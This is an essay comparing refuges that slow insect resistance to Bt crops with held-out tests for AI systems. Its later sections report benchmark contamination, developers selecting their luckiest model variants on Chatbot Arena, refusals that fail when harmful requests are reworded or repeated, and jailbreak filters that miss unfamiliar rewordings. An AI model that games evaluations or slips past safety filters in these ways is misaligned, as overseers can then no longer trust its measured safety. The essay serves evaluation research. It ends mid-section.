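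However, slow development doesn't always favour resistance. In *Effects of Bt Cotton and Cry1Ac Toxin on Survival and Development*, Liu, Tabashnik and colleagues (2001) found that resistant pink bollworms developed more slowly and survived less well on Bt cotton. Slower development could lead them to mate with each other, which favours resistance, but lower survival works against it.

The seed blend, on the other hand, may have performed worse than it would in a field. Bt and ordinary roots were tangled together in small containers, so larvae could easily crawl between them. Some may have eaten all the ordinary roots and been left with only Bt ones. The blend also contained 10 percent refuge, while the block represented 20 percent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of refuge size.

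### Cause and chance

When cages start with the same stock of insects and differ only in their refuges, a consistent difference in resistance must come from the refuges. Field records rarely support that conclusion, because regions with more refuge may also have different weather, crops and spraying habits. The cage trials show that a supply of susceptible insects can itself slow resistance. They also show that spraying the refuge can undo part of the benefit even while the pest stays scarce, an effect that would be very hard to detect from farm reports.

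Chance affects results more in a cage than in a field of millions of insects. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their three-generation experiment from a starting frequency of 4 percent, populations fell to between 5 and 158 pupae. Allele frequencies then varied so much that the researchers could not detect any effect of the engineered males on them, and the experiment was ended after two generations. Using several cages per treatment helps to distinguish real effects from chance variation. Deitloff and colleagues had only one strain for each treatment, so some of the differences they found may have been peculiar to those four strains.

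Resistance can also be easier to delay in laboratory insects than in wild ones. In Zhou's cages, resistant pairs laid the fewest eggs, and resistant males won fewer matings than susceptible males. A wild population without those handicaps could evolve resistance faster with the same refuge. In every trial, the refuge was also as large as the design required, because the experimenters planted it themselves and had no harvest to lose.

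The same kind of experiment could test a refuge in AI training, where developers leave out a monitor's penalty for a share of the training. Researchers would train several copies of one model for each share tested, keep everything else the same, and measure how much misbehaviour the monitor still caught.

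## What happened to refuges in farmers' fields

Farmers have planted Bt crops since 1996, and refuges have ranged from most of a region's farmland to almost none of it. Records from these fields provide a full-scale test of the refuge theory, though a less controlled one than the cage trials.

### Counting cases of resistance

Entomologists count resistance by cases, which Tabashnik defines in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* as the response of one pest species to one Bt toxin in one country. A case counts as practical resistance when more than half the insects in a population are resistant and someone has reported that the crop works less well. A significant fall in susceptibility that doesn't meet those criteria counts as an early warning.

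*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* reviewed 73 cases in 24 pest species and is the source for the rise mentioned earlier, from 3 cases of practical resistance in 2005 to 26 by 2020. By 2022, 30 of the 80 cases Tabashnik had tracked were practical resistance. The latest count, at least 35 cases in 11 species and eight countries, comes from *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt* (Wang, Kerns and colleagues, 2026).

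These totals are a rough measure. A beetle that resists four toxins in one country adds four cases, even if one genetic change protects it against three of them. Resistance that spreads from one county to the rest of the country isn't counted again. The total also grows with the area planted. From 1996 to 2005, 3 cases appeared while Bt crops covered an average of 12.9 million hectares a year. From 2006 to 2016, 13 cases appeared while the average was 63.8 million. That is about two cases per 10 million hectares in both periods, so the faster rise doesn't show that refuges had stopped working.

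### Dose, refuge size and resistance

Courthouse News reported on an earlier review by Tabashnik's team, which covered 36 cases up to 2016. Pests had evolved practical resistance in 16 of them, after about five years on average, and had stayed susceptible in 17. The other three showed early warnings of resistance.

For 30 of these cases, researchers could judge whether the crop delivered a high dose, which makes resistance recessive. The dose was high in 9 of the 13 cases where the pest had stayed susceptible, and in none of the 17 with practical resistance or an early warning. If the dose made no difference, a split that extreme would occur by chance about once in 20,000 times. That figure overstates the evidence because it treats the cases as independent, even though 11 of the 17 came from three species. Carrière and Tabashnik cite a smaller review of single-toxin crops with similar results: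 resistance was recessive in six of nine cases where fewer than 1 percent of insects were resistant, and in none of five cases of practical resistance.

The pests that evolved practical resistance averaged 4.2 generations a year on Bt crops, and those that stayed susceptible averaged 4.1, so fast breeding doesn't explain the difference.

The evidence on refuge size is less systematic. In four of the 13 cases where resistance hadn't increased, the crop didn't produce a high dose of the toxin. Two of those pests had had little exposure to the toxin, and for a third, the laboratory test may have overstated how dominant the resistance was. The fourth was the cotton bollworm in Australia, where growers had to keep at least 70 percent of their cotton free of Bt.

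Fred Gould, who had called the Bt broccoli trial only a first step, told Courthouse News that the review was "strong evidence" that the high-dose and refuge strategy was working.

### Pink bollworm in three countries

Pink bollworm larvae feed mainly on cotton, so the share of non-Bt cotton is a fair measure of their refuge. Tabashnik and Carrière (2019), in *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm*, compare the pest's history in the three largest cotton-producing countries:

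| | United States | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxins and first planting | Cry1Ac, 1996 | Cry1Ac, 2002; Cry1Ac with Cry2Ab, 2006 | Cry1Ac, 2000 |
| Non-Bt cotton | Refuges from 1996 to 2005 | Scarce | Scarce at first, then 25% of plants in fields sown with second-generation seed |
| Outcome | No resistance; pest eradicated by 2018 | Practical resistance to both toxins | Low resistance that rose and then fell |

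Arizona growers planted refuges for a decade, and resistance to Bt cotton did not spread, though it had seemed likely to. The pink bollworm has five generations a year there, more than half the state's cotton was Bt from 1997, and researchers had already bred resistant strains in the laboratory. Some models predicted that pests could overcome Bt crops in as little as three years.

Refuges may not have been the only thing that delayed resistance. The 1997 Arizona estimate mentioned earlier put the frequency of the resistance allele at roughly 0.1, about a hundred times the usual threshold for "rare". In the one-gene model with h = 0 and a 50 percent refuge, an allele starting at that frequency passes one half in only 12 generations, or less than three years. Either the estimate was too high or something else, such as a fitness cost, also held resistance back.

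From 2006 the United States used sterile moths instead. By 2014, crews had released 11.4 billion of them over Arizona's cotton, ten times as densely over ordinary cotton as over Bt cotton. A wild moth that mates with a sterile one leaves no offspring, whether or not it carries a resistance allele. The sterile moths reduced the pest's numbers and replaced refuges as the source of mates for resistant survivors, so only the first ten years of this record are evidence about refuges. Between 2010 and 2018, inspectors found no larvae in 86,413 bolls of non-Bt cotton. By the rule of three, this gives 95% confidence that at most about one boll in 29,000 held a larva. The US Department of Agriculture declared the pest eradicated in 2018.

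Indian farmers seldom planted refuges, and by 2019 Bt varieties made up 94 percent of the country's cotton. The first evidence of practical resistance to Cry1Ac came from insects collected about six years after Cry1Ac cotton went on sale, and the evidence for Cry2Ab came from insects collected about eight years after the two-toxin cotton was introduced. By the usual definition of practical resistance, more than half the insects in the affected populations were resistant. Tabashnik and Carrière now consider other measures essential in India, including a shorter cotton season and the destruction of crop residues.

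In China, resistance to Cry1Ac began to rise while refuges were scarce, then fell after farmers switched to second-generation hybrid cotton seed. Crossing Bt cotton with ordinary cotton produces hybrids with one copy of the toxin gene. When those hybrids are bred together, a quarter of their offspring inherit no copy, so farmers who sowed this seed had non-Bt plants scattered through their fields. They apparently chose it because it seemed profitable, and did not know that they were planting a refuge.

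*Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops* (Yan, Jing and Wang, 2026) ranks the three countries in the same order, with the United States as a success, China as an early warning and India as a case of practical resistance. Yan works for the seed company Syngenta.

The contrast between the United States and India is the most striking, but it is hard to interpret because resistance would probably have evolved faster in India even with equal refuges. Cry1Ac cotton met the high-dose standard against pink bollworm in the United States and China, but not in India. China's record is more informative because refuges there were scarce at some times and plentiful at others, while the pest, region and toxin stayed the same.

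However, the one-gene model suggests that the extra refuge in China was not enough on its own to reverse resistance. Without fitness costs, a refuge can only slow resistance. In pests without practical resistance, Carrière and Tabashnik found that resistance carried an average fitness cost of 30 percent, and that resistant insects' survival on Bt plants was on average 43 percent as high as on ordinary ones. In the model, recessive resistance with these average traits would decline only if non-Bt plants made up at least about half of the crop. With 25 percent non-Bt plants, it would decline only if something else changed, such as if the fitness cost were larger or also affected RS insects.

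### Cotton bollworm in northern China

The cotton bollworm, *Helicoverpa armigera*, feeds on many crops, so farmers can create a refuge for it without planting non-Bt cotton. Millions of small farmers in northern China have grown Cry1Ac cotton since 1997. Guan and colleagues tracked a resistance mutation there by testing the DNA of nearly 11,000 moths and measured resistance directly in about 129,000 larvae.

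The mutation is at least partly dominant, with estimates of its dominance (h) ranging from 0.56 to 1. Its frequency rose from 0.001 in 2006 to 0.10 in 2016. It was still 0.10 in 2020, although theory had predicted a further rapid rise. The share of larvae that survived a diagnostic dose rose from 0.93 percent in 2010 to 7.6 percent in 2016. It was 9.3 percent in 2020, but the increase since 2016 was not statistically significant.

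Meanwhile, farmers had cut their cotton planting from 2.9 million hectares in 2010 to 0.64 million in 2019. Labour had become more expensive, cotton prices had fallen and government policy favoured corn. None of the region's corn, peanuts or soybeans made Bt toxins, and bollworms eat all three. After adjusting for the number of moths each crop produces, Guan and colleagues estimated that the refuge averaged 66 percent from 2007 to 2015 and 85 percent from 2016 to 2019.

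They then simulated the mutation's spread from 2006 under three assumptions about which plants acted as refuges:

| Plants acting as refuges | Frequency of the mutation |
|---|---|
| None | Above 0.75 by 2007 |
| Non-Bt cotton only | Above 0.75 by 2009 |
| Non-Bt cotton and other crops | 0.13 in 2020 |
| Observed in the field | 0.10 in 2020 |

The mutation may have stopped spreading because its harms had grown to equal its benefits. RS insects gain an advantage on Bt cotton and show no detectable loss of fitness on other plants, where RR insects lose 36 percent. When the mutation is rare, nearly all its carriers are RS, so it spreads. As it becomes more common, a growing share of its carriers are RR, so more of them lose fitness on other plants.

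In the one-gene model, the two effects balance at a frequency of about 0.28 with a 66 percent refuge. With an 85 percent refuge, they balance at about 0.11, close to the observed 0.10. These estimates use Guan and colleagues' values for dominance, fitness cost and incomplete resistance, and assume that no SS larvae survive on Bt cotton.

Growers sprayed cotton against bollworms less often after 2015, at 1.6 times a year compared with 2.2 before, so insecticide killing more of the moths that had survived the toxin is unlikely to explain why resistance slowed. They sprayed the refuge crops slightly more, which should have weakened the refuge. Guan and colleagues say they can't rule out causes they didn't examine, and they had no comparison region where cotton remained common.

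The larger refuge also had costs. As cotton declined, moths became more abundant, and other crops suffered more damage and received more insecticide.

### Western corn rootworm

Rootworm corn met hardly any of the conditions that help a refuge delay resistance. As already described, the dose was weak and resistance was not recessive. Resistance also often carried little or no fitness cost, and resistance alleles were common from the start. *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* cites an estimated allele frequency of 0.05 to 0.20, based on laboratory populations.

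Under those conditions, even a large refuge delays resistance only briefly. If R starts at 0.1 and h is 0.3, R passes one half in the one-gene model after three generations with a 20 percent refuge, and after eight with a 50 percent refuge. The beetle has one generation a year, so these delays are three and eight years.

The first Bt corn against rootworm, which made the toxin Cry3Bb1, went on sale in 2003. In 2009, farmers in Iowa reported severe root damage to this corn. Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues (2011), in *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm*, found that the damaged fields had grown Cry3Bb1 corn for at least three years in a row. The more years a field had grown it, the better the offspring of that field's beetles survived on it.

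That link between a field's own history and its resistance did not last. For *Effects of field history on resistance to Bt maize* (2018), Shrestha, Dunbar and colleagues collected beetles in 2013 and 2014 from four kinds of field, including some where farmers rotated corn with other crops. All the populations were resistant to Cry3Bb1.

Beetles collected in 2011 and 2012 also resisted two other toxins, mCry3A and eCry3.1Ab, which are chemically similar to Cry3Bb1, even though corn with eCry3.1Ab wasn't yet on sale. Resistance to a less similar toxin, Cry34/35Ab1, appeared in beetles collected in 2013. By 2017 two Iowa populations resisted all four toxins. Resistant insects can damage the corn's roots, and each ring of roots that a plant loses cuts its yield by 15 to 17 percent.

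The newest rootworm corn adds RNA interference, which switches off a gene that the beetle needs. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (Tabashnik and Carriere, 2025) links Bt resistance to greater damage to this corn too. *Sequential evolution of resistance by western corn rootworm* recommends larger refuges and more varied pest control where resistance already exists.

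It is hard to tell from the field reports how much the lack of refuges contributed to resistance, because it occurred alongside other risk factors. Penn State Extension's *Managing Western Corn Rootworm Resistance to Bt on the Fringe* describes problem fields in the central Corn Belt where farmers had grown corn with the same toxin for several years in a row. On some farms, refuges were also missing, too small or too far away. EPA's *Framework to Delay Corn Rootworm Resistance* lists much the same risk factors.

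Crop rotation matters a great deal in controlling rootworm because the larvae live mainly on corn roots. Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers' profits* (2025) describes an analysis of 12 years of data from ten states. Farmers in the east and west of the Corn Belt planted rootworm Bt corn at similar rates, but farmers in the east rotated their crops more. From 2014 to 2016, estimated losses to rootworm were 8.5 bushels an acre in the east and 47.5 in the west.

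### Which comparisons support a causal reading

The two Chinese records are the best field evidence that refuges slow resistance. Each follows one pest in one region as its refuge grew, so differences between countries can't explain the change. Farmers changed their crops or seed for economic reasons, so a wider effort against resistance is also an unlikely explanation. For the bollworm, Guan and colleagues used a previously published genetic model, which got the direction of the change right and came close to the actual frequency of resistance.

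Neither record is an experiment, so something else could have changed at the same time. Cage trials can rule that out, but they are small and short. The two kinds of evidence support each other because the objections to one mostly don't apply to the other.

Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence. A country that enforces refuges may also monitor pests more closely and withdraw failing crops sooner. The pests also differ in how dominant their resistance is and how well resistant insects survive on the Bt crop. Either trait can change how fast resistance evolves, even with the same refuge.

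Comparisons between AI developers would have the same weakness. A company that reserves some of its safety tests is probably careful in other ways, so a good safety record would be weak evidence of the reserve's value. If a budget cut or another unrelated event led a company to stop reserving tests, and its record then changed, that would be more informative.

### Corn earworm and Vip3A

The corn earworm, *Helicoverpa zea*, is a close relative of the cotton bollworm. Tabashnik contrasts its history in the United States with the bollworm's in Australia, where Cry1Ac cotton also fell short of a high dose. Australian growers planted the 70 percent refuge until they switched completely to two-toxin cotton in 2004, and the bollworm there is still susceptible to both toxins. American growers could plant refuges as small as 4 percent, and corn earworms were resistant to Cry1Ac by 2002. Single-toxin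 cotton stayed on sale alongside two-toxin cotton until 2010, and resistance to the second toxin, Cry2Ab, followed.

Refuge size is only one possible explanation. Growing single-toxin and two-toxin plants at the same time can also speed up resistance, as it did in the broccoli experiments. American corn earworms were also exposed to Bt toxins in both corn and cotton, whereas cotton is Australia's only Bt crop.

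The earworm's resistance to the older toxins has left American growers dependent on Vip3A, a Bt protein that binds to different gut receptors. The version in crops is Vip3Aa. *Fitness costs associated with Vip3Aa resistance on various hosts in Helicoverpa zea* calls it the only Bt protein still effective against the pest in the United States.

Vip3A still works in the United States. In *Bt Corn Stands Strong Against Insect Threats*, Martin (2026) reports that corn with Vip3A had the least earworm damage in recent South Carolina trials, while resistance had weakened some of the older toxins. In July 2026, Yan and colleagues also classed the American evidence on Vip3A as only an early warning of resistance. However, Wang and colleagues write that practical resistance to Vip3A has already been reported in this species in Brazil.

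The resistance alleles are no longer very rare in the United States. *Resistance to Vip3Aa* gives frequencies of up to 0.0155 from breeding tests and 0.032 to 0.115 from sentinel plots. Resistance was functionally recessive in all five strains that Wang and colleagues studied, which may help explain why the crop still works. Only about one insect in 4,000 would have two copies of the allele at a frequency of 0.0155, rising to about one in 76 at 0.115.

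The older toxins may still make Vip3A more effective. Wang and colleagues bred earworms that resisted Cry1Ac, Cry2Ab and Vip3Aa, then fed them all three toxins at once. At the higher of two concentrations, 9 of 64 larvae survived, compared with about 40 expected if the toxins had acted independently. If the same thing happens in the field, it could slow resistance to Vip3A, but it could also hide that resistance from monitors, because the sentinel plots grow corn that makes both Vip3A and an older toxin.

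## What fresh questions reveal about AI benchmarks

Evaluators can write new questions for an old AI benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing systems) using the original method, whereas nobody can rerun the history of Bt cotton. If systems do worse on the new questions, their old scores may have been too high.

A lower score on new questions can have at least four causes, and each needs a different check:

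| Possible cause | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Systems memorised the old items in training | Reword the old items, or test systems whose training data is older than the benchmark |
| Developers kept whatever raised the old score (adaptive reuse) | Split one set of items at random and hide half the scores |
| The new items are harder | Give both sets to people, or to systems that have seen neither |
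| Chance | Use more items and calculate the margin of error |

### New photographs for ImageNet

Systems tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, have to name the object in each one. After researchers had tuned their systems against the same test photographs for almost ten years, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test. They collected 10,000 photographs from the same website, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check them under nearly the same instructions.

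Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best system dropped from 83 percent to 72 percent. With 10,000 photographs, chance explains about one point of the drop.

The ranking hardly changed, which is evidence against adaptive reuse as the main cause of the drop. If reuse were the main cause, the newest systems should have lost the most, because their designers had the most old scores to learn from. Instead, they lost slightly less than older systems. The accuracy of AlexNet, a much earlier system, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent, and the best system's lead over it grew from 26.4 to 28.2 percentage points.

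Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder. The workers had picked out photographs of a named object from a grid, and they chose some photographs more often than others. In the version of the new test with the 12-point average drop, an average of 73 percent of workers had chosen each photograph. In a version made from the most popular photographs, that average was 93 percent, and accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. Both versions had correct labels, so an apparently minor decision about which photographs to include changed the scores by 14 points.

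This explanation is incomplete. Workers chose the original photographs 71 percent of the time, so the version with the large drop matched them most closely on this measure. Reuse could also have inflated every system's score by about the same amount without changing the ranking.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Splitting a set of test items at random avoids the problem of new items being harder. For each competition, Kaggle randomly divides the test items into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their public scores while the competition is running and their private scores when it ends. Also in 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

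They found little or no evidence that adaptive reuse had inflated the public scores. The evidence was clearer among the top tenth of entries, but even there the inflation was usually about one point or less. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later history of the company, also reports that public and private scores generally rise together, though with considerable variance.

Among the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, five had unusually large gaps. One hadn't split its items at random, and the others had very small test sets or items that weren't independent. One public test had only 90 items, and another competition had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive reuse. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites related work in which scores often fell on fresh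 data after tuning, especially for datasets of about 1,000 observations or fewer.

Entrants who deliberately tuned to the public score could still overestimate how well they would do. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest about detecting the Higgs boson. One team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it led the public leaderboard but finished eighth.

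### Why reuse did so little harm

The largest of these competitions had 35,247 submissions and a public test of 249,344 items. On a yes-or-no test of that size, the majority-vote attack with that many randomly guessed entries would inflate the final score by about 8 points. But the real entries scored almost the same on the public and private tests.

Real entrants were trying to solve the problem, and most of them built similar systems with standard tools. Recht and colleagues point out that reusing a test set is harmful only if developers can choose among systems whose test scores differ a lot from their true accuracy. If every plausible system makes much the same mistakes, few will score well by luck. Researchers may also have unintentionally followed something like the Ladder by paying attention to a new system only when it clearly beat the record.

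Neither explanation is very reassuring about safety tests. Most have far fewer than 10,000 items, and developers under pressure to fix a particular failure may act more like the Higgs team. A preserved ranking is also less useful for safety, because a developer deciding whether to release a chatbot needs to know how often it fails, while a buyer choosing between two image classifiers may only need to know which is better.

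### Grade-school arithmetic

The ImageNet systems learned from a separate set of training photographs, so they had little opportunity to memorise the test. Language models learn from text collected across the web, where people post benchmark questions and their answers. An early warning came from GPT-4, which solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces but none of 10 recent ones (Truong, Wang and colleagues, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*). If GPT-4 had been equally likely to solve old and new problems, the chance of such an extreme split would have been about 1 in 185,000. The split is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had memorised the older problems, since the recent ones might have been harder.

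The first clean comparison controlled for difficulty. It used GSM8k, a public set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models. The writers matched the new problems to GSM8k in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

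Several checks suggested that the two sets were equally hard. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k came out, also did about equally well on both sets. These models served the same purpose as the unexposed insect colonies used in resistance monitoring.

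Some newer models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems than on the old ones. With about 1,200 problems in each set and accuracy near 80 percent, chance can produce a difference of about 3 points, and the worst result among dozens of models will be partly bad luck. The pattern across model families is more convincing, because nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did better on the old problems.

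Even these models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models showed almost no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that having seen the answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. If they are right, the lack of a drop doesn't show that a test stayed out of the training data.

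Memorisation explained only part of the drop in the other models. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems, a sign of having seen it before, tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was modest. One of the models with the largest drops assigned that text a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this scoring model passed on information about the correct solutions. Developers may also have collected training problems similar to those in the benchmark, or chosen the final version of a model by its benchmark score. Removing exact copies of test items from the training data would not prevent any of these three effects.

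### Memorised items in newer models

Writing a matched set of new questions is expensive, so many recent studies change the old ones instead. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each original question with a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, so a higher score on the original wording suggests that the model memorised the question. Newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen the test, so either could explain why they outscore older ones. Comparing the same model's results on two versions of a question avoids this problem.

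As the paper's title states, contamination raised scores but seldom changed the models' ranking. This could happen if most models learned from much the same web pages. As with ImageNet, the result is much more reassuring for people comparing models than for people who need the actual failure rate.

Another method is to hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. In a multiple-choice question, the hidden part might be one of the wrong answers, which a model can't easily work out from the rest. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three correctly filled in the hidden parts of existing benchmark questions substantially more often than those of newly generated ones. They sometimes succeeded on the new questions too, possibly because the answer options followed a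 pattern, so a correct guess isn't proof of memorisation.

The most recent evidence is more worrying. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that leading models' scores fell by 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points in tests on modified versions of familiar tasks. It also reports that base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, reproduced complete benchmark questions and their reference answers, even though neither was in the text the models were given.

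The reproduced answers are stronger evidence of memorisation than the lower scores, because changing a task can accidentally make it harder. Even small corrections can change a score substantially. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reran the same GPT-4 model on a benchmark of office tasks after fixing errors in the tasks and the grading. The fixes affected about 14 percent of the tasks, and the model's score rose from 49 to 57 percent. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination‑Resistant*, similarly object that rewording questions can change their difficulty.

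*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private held-out set of questions addresses only one. Another kind arises during a test run, as might happen if an AI agent found the answers online, so nobody can rule it out when the benchmark is released. The exact number of kinds is uncertain. When two outside readers used the scheme to classify documents, their agreement was low, with a median of 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

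### Picking the best of many variants

Developers can still choose their luckiest result when a benchmark gets new questions every day. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types any request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model. Because visitors keep supplying new requests, a model can't memorise the test in advance.

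Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many models privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so two identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. With the same margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. (The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* allow the variants to differ in quality, but the reported gains are inconsistent: about 100 points from 10 variants in one place, and about 50 from 20 in another.)

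In a second trial, two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, which is a legitimate reason to prefer one version. A developer could remove the part due to luck by collecting new votes on the chosen version and publishing only the score from those votes.

Private testing also gives companies more of the visitors' requests, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70 percent Arena data, it won 49.9 percent of comparisons on a test built from similar requests, up from 23.5 percent with no Arena data. It improved little on other kinds of tasks. The model had adapted to what the site's visitors tend to ask, and testing it on new requests from the same visitors would not reveal that.

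Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site and competes with the companies that benefited. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies would be easy for others to repeat.

### Right once and right every time

A high score can also hide failures that appear only when someone asks again. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 new prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They wrote the prompts in groups of four close variants and tested 18 models on them.

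The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try, they averaged 86 percent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4. Mistakes in interpreting images made up 73 percent of the wrong answers.

This drop comes from scoring the same prompts more strictly. A model that is right 97 percent of the time will be right four times in a row only about 89 percent of the time, if its errors are independent. The drop is not a sign of memorisation, since the prompts were new and there was no older set to compare them with. The prompts were also harder for AI than randomly chosen easy questions would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries.

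A safety test that sends each harmful request once could miss the same kind of inconsistency. If a chatbot refuses a request 97 percent of the time and each reply is independent, someone who asks ten times has about a 26 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

### Rewritten safety prompts

There is much less evidence on whether models have memorised public safety tests. The closest studies mostly reword old requests. A proper counterpart to GSM1k would compare refusal rates on old requests with those on new requests of the same kind.

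The largest measured difference comes from *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), which used harmful requests from public sets. The median refusal rate among the models tested was 94 percent on one set and 65 percent on requests with altered surface wording. Rates ranged from 62 to 98 percent on the first set and from 32 to 79 percent on the reworded requests.

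That is a bigger drop than any of the benchmark studies found, but the study wasn't designed to detect memorisation. Rewording may make a harmful request harder to recognise. A model that relies on keywords would miss the reworded version whether or not the original had been in its training data. Evaluators could separate the two explanations by also writing new harmful requests and rewording those. If rewording reduced refusals just as much for the new requests, memorisation would be an unlikely cause.

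Memorisation also can't explain the earliest high scores on AdvBench, because the set was new when those models were tested. Its creators reported in 2023 that safety-trained models refused nearly all of its plain requests, according to the review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). That left later models almost no room to improve by having seen the set.

Other rewriting studies measure something different. *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment* (2026) rewrote 100 records of unsafe behaviour by AI agents to make the danger harder to spot. Models ranked in much the same order whichever of three AI systems did the rewriting. But the new versions were harder by design, so a lower score on them doesn't show whether a model memorised the originals. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses groups of paraphrases to find harmless requests that a model answers in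 one wording and refuses in another.

The public sets may also be too small to reveal a modest effect. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) combined 30 new requests with 200 from HarmBench, 520 from AdvBench and 313 from StrongREJECT, all of which are public. Removing 183 near-duplicates and 5 other items left 875. Near-duplicates add little information, and *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) warns that treating near-duplicates or repeated runs as independent makes a contamination check look more powerful than it is.

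Suppose evaluators wrote 200 new requests to match the 200 from HarmBench, and a model refused about 94 percent of each set. Chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 5 points. Detecting a gap of 2 points would take more than 1,000 requests in each set.

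## How well reserved attacks predict new ones

New requests of a familiar kind can show that an old refusal rate was too high. They can't show how a system will handle a kind of attack that nobody had thought of when the test was written. That depends on how far the reserved attacks differ from the ones developers worked with, and people use "held out" for very different distances:

| What developers had not used | What a good score supports |
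|---|---|
| New requests with known attacks | The defence doesn't rely on remembering particular requests |
| New wording of a known attack | It doesn't rely on the attack's exact text |
| A whole family of attacks | It carries over to at least one kind of attack that it wasn't built for |
| Attacks that appeared after the defence was fixed | It coped with what people sent during that period |
| Adaptive attacks | It withstood one attacker with a certain skill, access and budget |

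A family is a group of attacks that work in broadly the same way. In the furniture shop example, messages from a pretend manager are one family and messages with a story are another. A new message from a pretend manager tests different wording within the same family, while the request for a poem tests a new family.

### New requests and new wording

Even the easiest kind of held-out test takes care. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise harmful chatbot replies. They had 563,216 replies to only 9,968 prompts, because they put the same prompts to many models in several ways. A random split of the replies would have left most prompts in both the training and test data, and a classifier could have scored well by memorising them. The researchers therefore kept all replies to the same prompt together, and used a separate final test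 set only after choosing their classifiers. The final set used the same four attack techniques as the training data, so it tests new prompts with known attacks.

That set had 42,899 replies but only 1,400 source questions. If some kind of failure never appeared in it, the rule of three would give its rate an upper limit of 0.007 percent counting replies, or 0.2 percent counting questions. The higher limit is safer because replies to the same question aren't independent.

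Defences can carry over well to new requests. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) tested a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. In most cases, the detector did only slightly worse on harmful goals absent from its calibration data than on familiar ones.

New wording can be harder for a filter to detect. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small filter for Russian and English on prompts with eight kinds of altered text. The filter missed 4.1 percent of harmful requests in their plain form and 30.7 percent after a kind of rewording that was not in its training data. It performed much better on two other unfamiliar alterations, which left the words unchanged.

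Another alteration appeared in both training and testing, but the two versions differed by a few characters. An early build of the filter missed 67.5 percent of harmful requests in the test version. The team then made the versions match and rebalanced the training data, and the released build missed 12.5 percent. The lower figure fairly measures how the filter now handles that alteration, but the alteration no longer counts as unseen.

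### Leaving out a whole family

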